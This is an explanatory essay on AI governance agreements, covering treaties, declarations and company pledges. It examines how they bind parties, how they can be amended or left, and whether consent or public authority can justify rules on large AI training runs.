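# Sources of Authority and Amendment Rules in Multi-Party Agreements on AI

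## What kinds of AI governance agreement are there, and what are their parts?

Since 2024, governments, companies and researchers have written a growing number of agreements on how to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). They range from a human-rights convention that dozens of states negotiated to a short pledge that six American companies signed at the White House. Some create legal duties, or will once enough states accept them, while others record an aim or a proposal. Lawyers study them using treaty law, which has settled rules on how states bind themselves. Philosophers and political scientists ask what gives anyone the right to make rules for others.

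An AI governance agreement might include the rule "No training run above a set size without inspection." A training run is the computation in which a developer builds an AI model from data. Developers usually measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs, and a limit stated in FLOP is a compute threshold. This wording leaves open whom the rule binds, which could be governments, the companies that run the data centres, or anyone with enough chips. It also leaves open the rule's source of authority. That may be consent, which is voluntary acceptance by those bound, or public authority, which is a right to make rules that bind people or states whether or not each has agreed. Nor does it specify who may change the rule later if smaller runs turn out to be just as dangerous, or if the threshold starts to catch models that nobody worries about.

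The answers depend heavily on the kind of text that contains the rule. A charter is the founding text of a shared arrangement, whatever its legal form. A party is a state, organisation or company that has accepted an agreement and is bound by it.

### Five kinds of agreement

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), opened for signature in September 2024, is an open treaty. A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organisations that is binding under international law. This one is open because countries outside the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, may join it, though a country that took no part in the drafting needs an invitation and the agreement of every existing party. Each member government must adopt or keep measures to make AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.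 The training-run rule would fit poorly in this convention, because Article 3 excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and a training run is normally part of that research. The convention applies to private companies only through their governments. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take other suitable measures, and it may change that declaration at any time.

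Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Whom an agreement like this binds depends largely on what powers the members have given the new body. The aims Xinhua reported for WAICO are broad. They include international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but no limit on AI training.

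Leaders can also issue a political declaration, which states a shared position without founding anything. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders and ministers asked companies to test models before release and asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The Call does not specify those thresholds or make testing mandatory, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

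A company pledge more directly involves the people who carry out training runs. On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who prefers the term "Super Intelligence" to "AI". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies' commitments: internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord therefore provides for a form of inspection, by auditors the companies choose.

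Some AI treaties are only drafts that no state has signed, so they bind nobody. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published one in November 2025. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published another in January 2026. These drafts are useful because a treaty text has to spell out terms, such as how it can be amended, that a declaration can leave vague.

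A text's title does not reliably show what kind of agreement it is. States use "agreement", "accord" and "declaration" loosely, and according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* the title normally has no overriding legal effect. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong was a treaty, while the states behind the 1992 Rio Declaration meant only to declare aspirations. The guide gives four conditions for a treaty. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the text, and it must be in writing. The leaders' Call is not a treaty because its parties did not intend to create legal rights and duties. The White House accord is not a treaty because companies lack treaty-making power. A head of state's signature beside theirs does not change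 this, nor does Trump's description of the result as "almost like a constitution", reported in Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'*.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two countries with the leading AI developers, have so far agreed to talk. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue between their governments during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the leaders' September summit in Washington, the two sides named it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", agreed to hold a meeting by November, and added a communication channel for AI incidents, which some people have likened to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid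 AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel should let either government promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. These arrangements do not restrict what anyone may build. A government could use the channel to warn of a dangerous training run, but neither government would have to stop the run or let an inspector in. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

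The newest development looks more like a rule. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese version, which is weaker and more general: Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so it cannot be a treaty in the sense above. Unwritten agreements between states can still bind if the parties mean them to, and the United Nations guide gives the example of a promise from one foreign minister to another. But it is hard for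 outsiders to tell what Trump and Xi meant, because they have only Bessent's and Xinhua's summaries.

### The life of an agreement

A treaty passes through a fixed series of steps and becomes binding later than most news reports of a "signing" suggest. The rules come mainly from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which was concluded in 1969 and took effect in 1980. The running example here is the Council of Europe's AI convention.

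During negotiation, delegates work out an agreement's content. For the Council of Europe's AI treaty, this stage began in 2019 with a committee that studied whether a treaty was feasible. A successor committee drafted and negotiated the text from 2022. The Council of Europe lists as participants its 46 member states, the European Union, observers including the United States, Japan and Canada, and six other states, including Australia and Uruguay. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry also took part. Companies could therefore influence the treaty's wording, although only states and the European Union may sign it.

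Adoption is the formal act that fixes the form and content of the proposed text. At an international conference, adopting a text takes a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. An international organisation usually adopts a text by a resolution of a representative body. The Council of Europe adopted its convention on 17 May 2024, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Adoption does not oblige any state to join, so a state that loses the vote on the training-run rule can still stay out.

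Signature comes next, and its effect depends on the treaty. For routine matters between two states, a "definitive signature" is often enough to bind them. Most larger treaties make signature subject to ratification, so a state that signs confirms the text and shows that it is willing to proceed, but does not yet consent to be bound. Signing does immediately oblige it to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that signed a treaty containing the training-run rule, then hurried its companies through giant uninspected runs before the treaty took effect, could at least be accused of breaching that duty.

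Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory accepts the treaty as binding, usually after domestic approval, such as a parliamentary vote. Other states can rely on that decision only when the government hands over a document recording its consent, normally to a depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's papers. Some countries call ratification "acceptance" or "approval", with the same legal effect. A state that never signed can often become bound in one step, called accession.

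A ratified treaty starts to bind only when it enters into force, and its text usually sets the conditions. Article 30 of the AI convention requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited its ratification document. The Council of Europe's website lists the Union under "Parties", though strictly a signatory becomes a party only when the treaty is in force for it.

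An amendment is a formal change to the main text that affects all the parties. If the treaty has no amendment clause, every party must consent. Treaty lawyers distinguish amendment from "modification", in which some parties change the terms among themselves but keep the original terms towards everyone else. Many agreements also allow technical adjustments, which change a number, list, definition or annex by a simpler procedure. In the imaginary rule, replacing "inspection" with "notification" would plainly be an amendment. Changing the set size might be a technical adjustment if the drafters put the figure in an annex, and the choice of procedure could decide whether the figure keeps pace with the technology.

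Withdrawal, which some treaties call denunciation, is a party's lawful exit. The AI convention lets a party give notice at any time without stating a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect a little over three months later. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. If the training-run rule let a party leave in three months, that party might be out before a large run had finished.

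Company pledges and declarations skip most of these steps. Their signatories negotiate and sign the text, which is then complete. Unless they have written down a procedure for changing or leaving it, they will have to work one out when they need it.

### Being bound, and having a reason to comply

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the White House accord "morally binding". For every kind of agreement, it matters whether the parties are also legally bound, meaning that a rule of some legal system applies to them and makes a breach unlawful. For treaties the basic rule is Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, which Trans-Lex reproduces: "Every treaty in force is binding upon the parties to it." Outlook India explained the accord's lack of legal force by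 noting that it is not federal law and sets no penalties, but only the first reason is decisive, because an agreement can be legally binding without penalties. The AI convention will have no court or sanctioning authority, only a conference of its parties, but it will bind them in law once it is in force.

A party is morally bound when it has a moral duty to do something, most obviously because it promised to. A company that makes a promise owes it to the people who rely on that promise to keep it, even when no one is watching. Outlook India read "morally binding" as a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure, which confuses this duty with a separate reason to comply. Investors and voters could put just as much pressure on a company that had promised nothing.

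A reason to comply is any consideration that favours following the rule, including self-interest. A laboratory in a country outside the treaty might admit inspectors because its customers insist on it, even if it has no legal duty to do so and perhaps no moral one. It is more worrying when a state has promised to comply and is legally bound to, but its interests favour breaking the rule because a rival seems about to pull ahead.

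### Two senses of legitimacy

Legitimacy concerns the body that makes or applies the rule. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if those under it believe it does. A survey, or a count of the governments that cooperate without being forced, can measure that belief, but judging whether it is correct requires arguments about consent, fair procedure, competence and the interests of those affected. For example, the UN Secretary-General's presence at the WAICO signing is some evidence that others recognise the new organisation, but it does not establish whether WAICO would have the right to regulate a laboratory in a country that did not join.

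Each kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. An inspectorate for large training runs might have every right to enter a data centre, yet the engineers there might refuse it entry and submit paperwork late because they regard it as a tool of a rival power. It could also lack rightful authority even if the engineers trusted it completely, because two governments had set it up without consulting the other countries whose safety depended on its work.

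## Why does consent bind a state to an agreement?

The usual justification for a treaty's authority over a state is that the state agreed to it. Lawyers treat this as close to obvious. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) notes in its preamble that the principles of free consent, good faith and *pacta sunt servanda* (Latin for "agreements must be kept") are universally recognised. It is harder to say why agreement has this effect, or whose agreement a government's signature represents.

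### The rule in treaty law

Under Article 26, quoted earlier, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a "third state" (one that is not a party) without its consent. Article 35 is stricter about duties, which the third state must accept expressly and in writing. If 40 states ratified the training-run rule, a 41st state with a large data centre would owe them nothing under the treaty, though there are other arguments for binding it.

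A state consents through an official act, such as ratification or any other method the parties have agreed on. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can act for their states without special papers, while other officials normally need a document called "full powers". Once a state has consented, it may not use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform, with a narrow exception for cases where the consent manifestly breached a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties.

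The Vienna Convention also lists problems that can invalidate consent, including an error about an essential fact, fraud by another negotiating state, bribery of the state's representative, threats against that representative, and threats of force against the state. Valid consent therefore requires an authorised person to make the decision with roughly accurate information and without coercion, but it does not require that the population wanted the treaty.

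### The regress problem

If a government asks why it must admit inspectors, its treaty partners can reply that it consented. But consent binds a state only if some earlier rule makes it binding. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention provides that treaties bind their parties, but the Convention is itself a treaty, so it can bind its parties only if treaties already bind. Another treaty confirming the Convention would raise the same question.

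The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it, so the Convention would not apply, as a treaty, to an AI agreement between the United States and China. Lawyers rely instead on customary international law, the rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and regard it as legally required. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the Convention as largely a codification of such rules, so it arguably binds even states that never joined it.

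But custom can bind a state that never explicitly consented to it, a problem discussed in *Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law*. So the rule that gives consent its force does not rest on explicit consent. *H.L.A. Hart on International Law* (Lesser, 2014) discusses the theory that states have only the obligations they impose on themselves. Hart, a legal philosopher, used the same point against this theory. A promise cannot create a duty unless a rule about promises already exists.

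The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen ended the regress differently. In his *General Theory of Law and State*, first published in 1945, a valid rule has "binding force" for the people whose behaviour it regulates, whether or not they obey it. If a thief escapes and the judge cannot punish him, the rule against theft is still valid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains, Kelsen thought that an "ought" conclusion always needs an "ought" among its premises, so evidence of what states do cannot alone establish what they ought to do. Each legal rule gets its validity from a higher one, and because the chain has to end, lawyers must presuppose the last rule, which Kelsen called the basic norm.

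An inspector's demand under an AI treaty gets its authority from the treaty, the treaty from the customary rule that treaties bind, and custom from a basic norm that makes custom a source of law. According to Edwards (2025), in *Hans Kelsen, international law and the 'primitive' legal order*, presupposing this norm also allowed Kelsen to treat international law as one unified system. It does not explain why anyone should presuppose the norm. On Kelsen's account, lawyers who reason about legal duties are already committed to it, but a government that wonders why it should care about legal duties has been given no reason to.

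In Hart's theory, a domestic legal system depends on a rule of recognition, a shared standard by which officials identify the law. The standard may refer to an authoritative text, legislation, custom or past court decisions, as Hart explained in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). The rule exists because officials accept and use it, and no higher rule has to validate it.

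Hart found no single standard that unifies the rules of international law. Lefkowitz (2020), in *H.L.A. Hart*, stresses that Hart still thought international law was law, but a set of rules rather than a system. On this view, the rule that treaties bind is just one of the rules that states accept. Hart called Kelsen's basic norm for international law a "useless reduplication" because it added only that states ought to observe rules they already accepted.

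Haque replies in *International Law* (EJIL: Talk!) that saying what states ought to do is different from saying what they accept. This seems right, and it exposes a gap in Hart's answer. General acceptance explains why diplomats and courts would treat a ratified AI treaty as law, but it does not give a government that no longer accepts the rule a reason to keep complying.

Acceptance is also a matter of degree. Haque quotes a 1968 essay in which Hart conceded that, for a system without central courts, someone would have to work out how much recognition is enough. Acceptance can also change. If states came to accept that a treaty ratified by two thirds of them bound all of them, that rule would be law under Hart's approach, and a treaty could bind a state that had not consented to it.

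Kelsen and Hart mainly explained how consent can have a legal effect, which is separate from the moral question of whether a state does wrong by breaking its word.

### The moral argument

The moral case for consent has three premises:

1. A voluntary undertaking creates a duty to do what one has undertaken.
2. A government can undertake duties for its people.
3. This state's government voluntarily undertook this agreement.

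If all three are true, the state has a moral duty to keep the agreement.

#### Why undertakings create duties

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why promises bind. He answered that commerce between people is enormously useful and would have no security if they did not keep their promises. People also cannot live together without laws and magistrates, and he thought this was reason enough to obey a government. He concluded that there is no point in tracing the duty to obey back to a promise, since the duty to obey and the duty to keep promises both rest on the needs of society.

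The same could be true of treaties. If states should keep an AI treaty because dependable limits on training runs make everyone safer, then they have that reason to observe the limits whether or not they signed, and the signature seems unnecessary.

Consent may be useful for choosing among possible schemes. Hume admitted that the general need for government often leaves it uncertain which government people should obey. Likewise, the danger of unchecked training runs does not determine which compute threshold or inspectorate states should adopt. Several schemes might work, and when a state agrees to one, it gives other states a reason to base their plans on that scheme. On this view, consent settles which scheme a state must follow, but much of the obligation comes from the need to have some scheme.

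The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, distinguished promising from consent in the strict sense. Someone who promises takes on duties about their own conduct, whereas someone who consents authorises another person to act and takes on a duty not to interfere. The training-run treaty would involve both, because a state would promise to declare its large runs and consent to inspectors entering its data centres.

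A promise to help with a murder creates no duty, because of what is promised. But Simmons argued that the bad character of the person who receives a promise does not cancel it. He also rejected John Rawls's claim that consent to clearly unjust institutions never binds, holding that such consent can create a real obligation, although the duty to fight injustice may outweigh it. A state that freely joined an AI treaty designed to protect the lead of two powers could escape it on grounds of unfairness only by showing that the terms were unfair enough to outweigh its promise.

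#### Whether a government can undertake duties for its people

This is the weakest part of the argument. The simplest defence is that the people authorised their government by consenting to it, but Hume found almost no such consent in history, since nearly all governments began in conquest or usurpation. Even in England's Revolution of 1688, a majority of about seven hundred people decided for almost ten million. An agreement in the distant past would not help either, because it would bind people today only if fathers could bind their children "even to the most remote generations".

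Hume also rejected the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language cannot simply leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would have to jump into the sea to escape the captain's rule.

Simmons worked out when silence counts as consent. His example is a chairman who proposes moving next week's board meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. The board members have consented because five conditions hold: they know that the chairman is asking for their consent, they have reasonable time to object, they know when that time ends, objecting is reasonably easy, and objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences. Their silence would not count as consent if the chairman required objectors to cut off an arm.

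Living in a country normally fails this test. Most people never face a clear choice about whether to accept their government, and leaving may mean losing their home, family and friends. Voting normally fails too, according to Simmons, because people can vote without intending to consent to anything.

*Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* (Dietrich, 2014) defends consent as a test of political authority against Hume's objections. Hume's history shows only that governments rarely pass this test. That does not save the argument about treaties, because if few governments have their citizens' consent, few can use it to bind those citizens to an AI agreement.

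Another approach relies on democracy instead of individual consent. Van Rooyen (2019), in *The Legitimacy of International Law*, concludes that state consent cannot make international law legitimate unless the individuals in the state have authorised it, arguably through deliberative democratic decision-making. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, starts from the fact that states reasonably disagree about what the law should be, and values the consent of democratic states because it gives their peoples an equal voice.

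These accounts have a large gap when applied to AI agreements. China does not choose its leaders in competitive national elections, yet an agreement on the most advanced AI would achieve much less without China. Treaty law avoids the problem by giving every state the capacity to make treaties, whatever its form of government. One could argue that the moral duty falls on the government that made the promise, even if it does not represent its people.

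This reply works fairly well for a promise not to endanger other countries. No government has a right to do a reckless training run that puts them at risk, so it arguably needs nobody's permission to promise not to. The reply works much less well for a treaty that commits a population, without consulting it, to decades of payments or to permanently giving up a valuable technology.

#### Whether states really consent

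Hume and Simmons directed these objections at the supposed consent of citizens, and states are in a different position. *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law* (Lister, 2011) defends a limited role for the actual consent of states, while acknowledging that this may now be a minority view. Drawing on John Locke's social contract theory, Lister argues that cooperation between states differs from cooperation within a state in ways that make actual consent both possible and appropriate. The argument covers much of international law, but Lister accepts that enforcing *jus cogens* norms, the small group of rules from which international law permits no exceptions, does not require a state's consent.

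States can actually consent to agreements because there are only about two hundred of them, they have officials whose job includes making agreements, and they keep dated records of what they agreed to. Even silence can count as consent. Under the Vienna Convention, if one state declares a reservation (an exception to its duties under a treaty) and another raises no objection for twelve months, the law normally treats the second state as having accepted it. Citizens have no comparable deadline for objecting when they are supposed to be consenting to their government.

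Lister's defence supports the claim that states consent, but it does not by itself show that a government's consent is also its people's. A dated signature also does not prove that a state had a real choice. Both problems arise together in actual treaty disputes. Craven's *The Ends of Consent* examines three situations in which consent is no longer enough to explain why a treaty binds: duress, succession and changed circumstances. An AI treaty could raise versions of all three.

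### Signing under threat of losing chips

Imagine a country whose AI companies rely entirely on imported chips. The exporting governments tell it to ratify a treaty on AI training runs or lose its supply, and it ratifies within a month.

Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state obtained it through the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of international law in the UN Charter. The conference that wrote the Vienna Convention condemned military, political and economic coercion in a separate declaration but left economic coercion out of the article, so the ratification probably stands. The case would be different if the exporters had bribed the country's foreign minister, threatened the minister personally, or lied about what the treaty required.

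Lawyers modelled state consent on private contract, as Besson describes, yet many domestic legal systems let a person escape a contract made under serious economic pressure. The narrower treaty rule is understandable, because governments constantly bargain with access to their markets, and a rule against all economic pressure would put a great many treaties in doubt. That is a reason to keep treaties stable, but it does not show that the importing country chose freely.

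Simmons held that coerced consent creates no moral obligation, although he thought the line between voluntary and coerced consent was very fuzzy. How much harm the country would have suffered by refusing clearly matters. It would be a setback if one chatbot company couldn't get the newest chips, but it could be a disaster if hospitals and banks lost the chips they run on.

Whether the exporters were entitled to withhold the chips also matters. If they had never promised to sell chips, they could describe their demand as an offer to trade chips for inspection, but if they threatened to break an existing supply agreement, the demand would look more like extortion. Their purpose matters too. Withholding chips to keep them out of a dangerous training run is easier to justify than withholding them to win an unrelated trade concession.

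If the pressure did amount to coercion, the country's agreement would not oblige it to admit inspectors, but it might still have a duty to do so because uninspected training runs endanger others. The agreement would also probably weaken if the country learned to make its own chips, since the exporters' threat was its main reason for joining.

### A new government disowns the signature

If an opposition party wins an election after promising to abandon a treaty that the previous government signed, its legal options depend on how far that government had gone toward committing the state to the treaty.

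If the old government only signed the treaty, subject to ratification, the new one can say that it does not intend to become a party. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, this ends the state's duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If the old government ratified the treaty, the new one inherits the obligation once the treaty is in force, because the party is the state rather than its leaders. The Convention does not list a change of government as a ground for ending a treaty, so the new leaders would need a lawful way to leave, such as a withdrawal clause. The Convention does not settle what happens to a treaty when a state breaks apart or a new state replaces it.

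The new government could borrow Hume's point about fathers and children, and ask why voters should be bound by leaders they have just removed. This objection to consent has some force, but Hume thought stability required newcomers to keep broadly to existing arrangements, because people are always dying and being born. Each generation might choose its own government, he wrote, if it replaced the last one all at once, like "silk-worms and butterflies". Hume was writing about constitutions, but a treaty that lapsed at every election would be just as hard to rely on.

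Another reason to honour the treaty is what Simmons, following Hart and Rawls, called the principle of fair play. People who accept the benefits of a just scheme of cooperation must do their part, even if they could enjoy those benefits without doing so. If other countries have postponed large training runs under the treaty, and the new government has gladly used the time to catch up, it owes them something in return, regardless of the old signature. This duty is weaker where the government could not really decline the benefit, as with a general reduction in danger.

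The case for disowning a treaty is strongest when a dictatorship signed it and an elected government now wants to leave. Treaty law makes no exception for such cases. Morally, the new government has a good claim that nobody entitled to speak for its people ever agreed, although it must still consider countries that relied on the treaty in good faith.

### A sudden jump in AI capability

Suppose the parties set their compute threshold on the assumption that only enormous training runs are dangerous. Then a company discovers a way to get the same capability with a hundredth of the computation. One party announces that, because of this discovery, it no longer has to follow the treaty.

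Article 62 of the Vienna Convention covers a fundamental change of circumstances, but it begins from the position that a state may not use such a change to leave. To get past this, the state must show all of the following:

- The change is fundamental, compared with the circumstances when the parties concluded the treaty.
- The parties did not foresee it.
- The earlier circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
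- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that remain.

The state would struggle to show that the change was unforeseen. Governments negotiate AI treaties largely because they expect rapid progress, and they may well say so in the preamble. The state could argue that it foresaw progress in general but not this leap. But in 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of the same doctrine to escape a dam treaty with Slovakia, partly because advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. It would be at least as hard to argue that advances in AI were unforeseen.

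The state would also struggle to show that its obligations had changed radically. It must still admit inspectors to runs above the threshold. The treaty is less useful because dangerous runs now fall below the threshold, but the state's duties have not grown. The argument would be stronger if computation became so cheap that thousands of ordinary companies crossed the threshold, and the state had to arrange thousands of inspections a year instead of a few.

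A state also cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty. For example, it could not invoke the discovery if its laboratories made it in a secret run that they should have opened to inspectors. Drafters could write down the assumptions that the threshold depends on, so that future governments can more easily prove that those assumptions were essential to the parties' consent.

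Even a good claim would not release the state at once. Under Article 65, it must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months for objections. If one of them objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. A party may start the Convention's conciliation procedure only if a further twelve months pass without a solution. The parties could therefore disagree for more than a year about whether the limit still applied.

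## Can an AI agreement bind states that never accepted it?

Suppose 40 countries ratify the training-run rule and a 41st, which has a large data centre, stays out and continues its own runs. It may attract more AI development, since companies there are the only ones free to train larger models. If those models are as dangerous as the 40 countries fear, one laboratory could cause the disaster they gave up their own runs to avoid. An AI treaty might therefore fail if one country refuses to join, whereas an extradition treaty would still work among its members.

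This is the main argument for giving some AI rules public authority. It has five premises:

1. A dangerous training run in one country endangers people in every country.
2. Rules that bind only willing states cannot reliably prevent such runs.
3. No state has a right to expose outsiders to that danger, whatever it has or hasn't signed.
4. States would respect this limit better by following a common rule than by each using its own judgement.
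5. Some institution is fit to make the rule, or states could build one.

If all five hold, the institution may bind a state that refuses to consent.

### From shared danger to public authority

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, starts from the danger that powerful AI, if people misuse it or lose control of it, can cause harm across borders. A government may therefore be unable to protect its own citizens without help from others. How likely such harm is remains disputed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full report behind MIRI's draft treaty, cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. In that survey, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI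 came to outperform humans at every task. Opinions like these show that the danger is credible but don't prove that it is real.

The same report gives a rough estimate of what a partial agreement would achieve. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries paused, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an outsider that kept improving its methods could match a 10²⁴-FLOP model with a 10²²-FLOP run after a little over four years. The MIRI draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires no report below 10²² FLOP.

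Andrew Guzman, a legal scholar, argued in *Against Consent* (2012) that international law gives consent too much weight. Requiring consent usually protects each state from rules that would leave it worse off, but it also lets one state block a rule that would do far more good than harm. Payments can sometimes solve this. If a limit is worth $10 billion a year to each of 40 countries and costs a 41st $50 billion a year, the 40 could compensate it and still gain $350 billion a year in total. But each of the 40 would rather the others paid, and the 41st has an incentive to ask for much more than $50 billion. Other countries might then start building data centres to be paid to stop. Guzman wanted states to keep consent as the normal rule while relying more on custom, the UN Security Council and international organisations.

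In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), Nico Krisch, also a legal scholar, examined how far states had moved in this direction on global public goods, which are benefits such as a stable climate that countries enjoy whether or not they help to provide them. Formal treaty-making had changed less than the title might suggest. Governments that found it too slow tended to bypass it through informal groups of states or unilateral action by a powerful one. American export controls on advanced chips fit this pattern, because they limit AI development in countries that never agreed to them. The practical alternative to a public authority may therefore be pressure from whichever state controls the supplies, with no common rules on how to use that pressure.

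The third premise is the easiest to accept. A factory owner may not poison a river, even if he never promised not to. But the 41st state may sincerely believe that its training run is safe, in which case it needs a reason to defer to anyone else's opinion.

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On Raz's "service conception", an authority exists to help its subjects do what they already have reason to do. Its directives bind them if they would act on those reasons better by following the directives than by relying on their own judgement. The directive should then replace their own weighing of the reasons, rather than be added as one more reason to weigh.

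States deciding alone about dangerous training runs would probably do badly on this test, because each has an interest in believing that its own companies are careful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a second, statistical problem. When any one of several actors can take a harmful step alone, the outcome depends on whichever of them most underestimates the harm. If ten states each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a catastrophic run to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Governments read the same research and share some mistakes, so the true figure could be lower, but a common rule would still remove much of this risk.

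Under Raz's test, an institution can have more authority over some states than over others. A country with no AI specialists might do much better by following an international threshold, while the United States could argue that it understands frontier models better than any inspectorate, though it would still be judging its own companies. Raz later added that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and a government could claim that its technology policy is one of them. That claim seems plausible for school software but much less so for a training run that might kill people abroad.

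The philosopher Stephen Darwall raised a more basic difficulty. Someone might manage their savings better by obeying a financial expert, but that doesn't give the expert a right to command them. An AI institution therefore needs more than good judgement to have a right to demand obedience.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane set out what that might be in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They meant legitimacy in the normative sense, the right to rule, and thought that state consent could not supply it alone, partly because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little choice. Their standard has several parts:

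- The institution must not commit serious injustices, such as violations of basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get.
- Its conduct must broadly match its own stated goals and procedures.
- Democratic states must continue to consent to it.
- It must release enough information for outsiders to judge its performance, and let them challenge the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

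An AI inspectorate could fail several of these conditions. If it demanded code from every laboratory but kept its findings secret, outsiders could not check whether it had provided any benefit. The condition about democratic states also makes legitimacy depend partly on consent again. If every democracy has to agree, the United States alone can deny the institution legitimacy. If only most have to agree, the institution could overrule the United States, the democracy with the most advanced AI companies.

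Eva Erman and Markus Furendal asked similar questions about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They objected that writers on AI governance often judge it only by its results. Good results matter, they argued, but political legitimacy also requires at least a minimum of democracy in how decisions are made, and they concluded that much existing global AI governance lacks it. On their view, a small group of experts would have no right to impose a compute threshold, even an excellent one.

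Democratic theorists often appeal to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This supports the 40 countries, because a run in the 41st endangers people who cannot vote there, but it also gives the 41st country's people a claim to a say in the limit, which might deprive them of jobs or medicines. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argued that, taken seriously, the principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. No AI institution will hold a world referendum, but it could let outsiders speak, propose changes and appeal before it applied a rule to them. An institution that refused even this would have a poor claim to public authority.

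### The legal routes to an outsider

The Security Council has the clearest legal power to bind states that object. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out its decisions. Under Article 2(6), the UN must also ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as peace and security require, though few states remain outside the UN, which has 193 members. The Council's authority thus comes partly from an unusual kind of consent, since each state agreed when it joined to obey decisions whose content it could not yet know.

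The UN Security Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures such as sanctions, and authorise force if those would be inadequate. A threat need not be military. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to the peace. A decision needs votes from nine of the 15 members, and fails if any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it.

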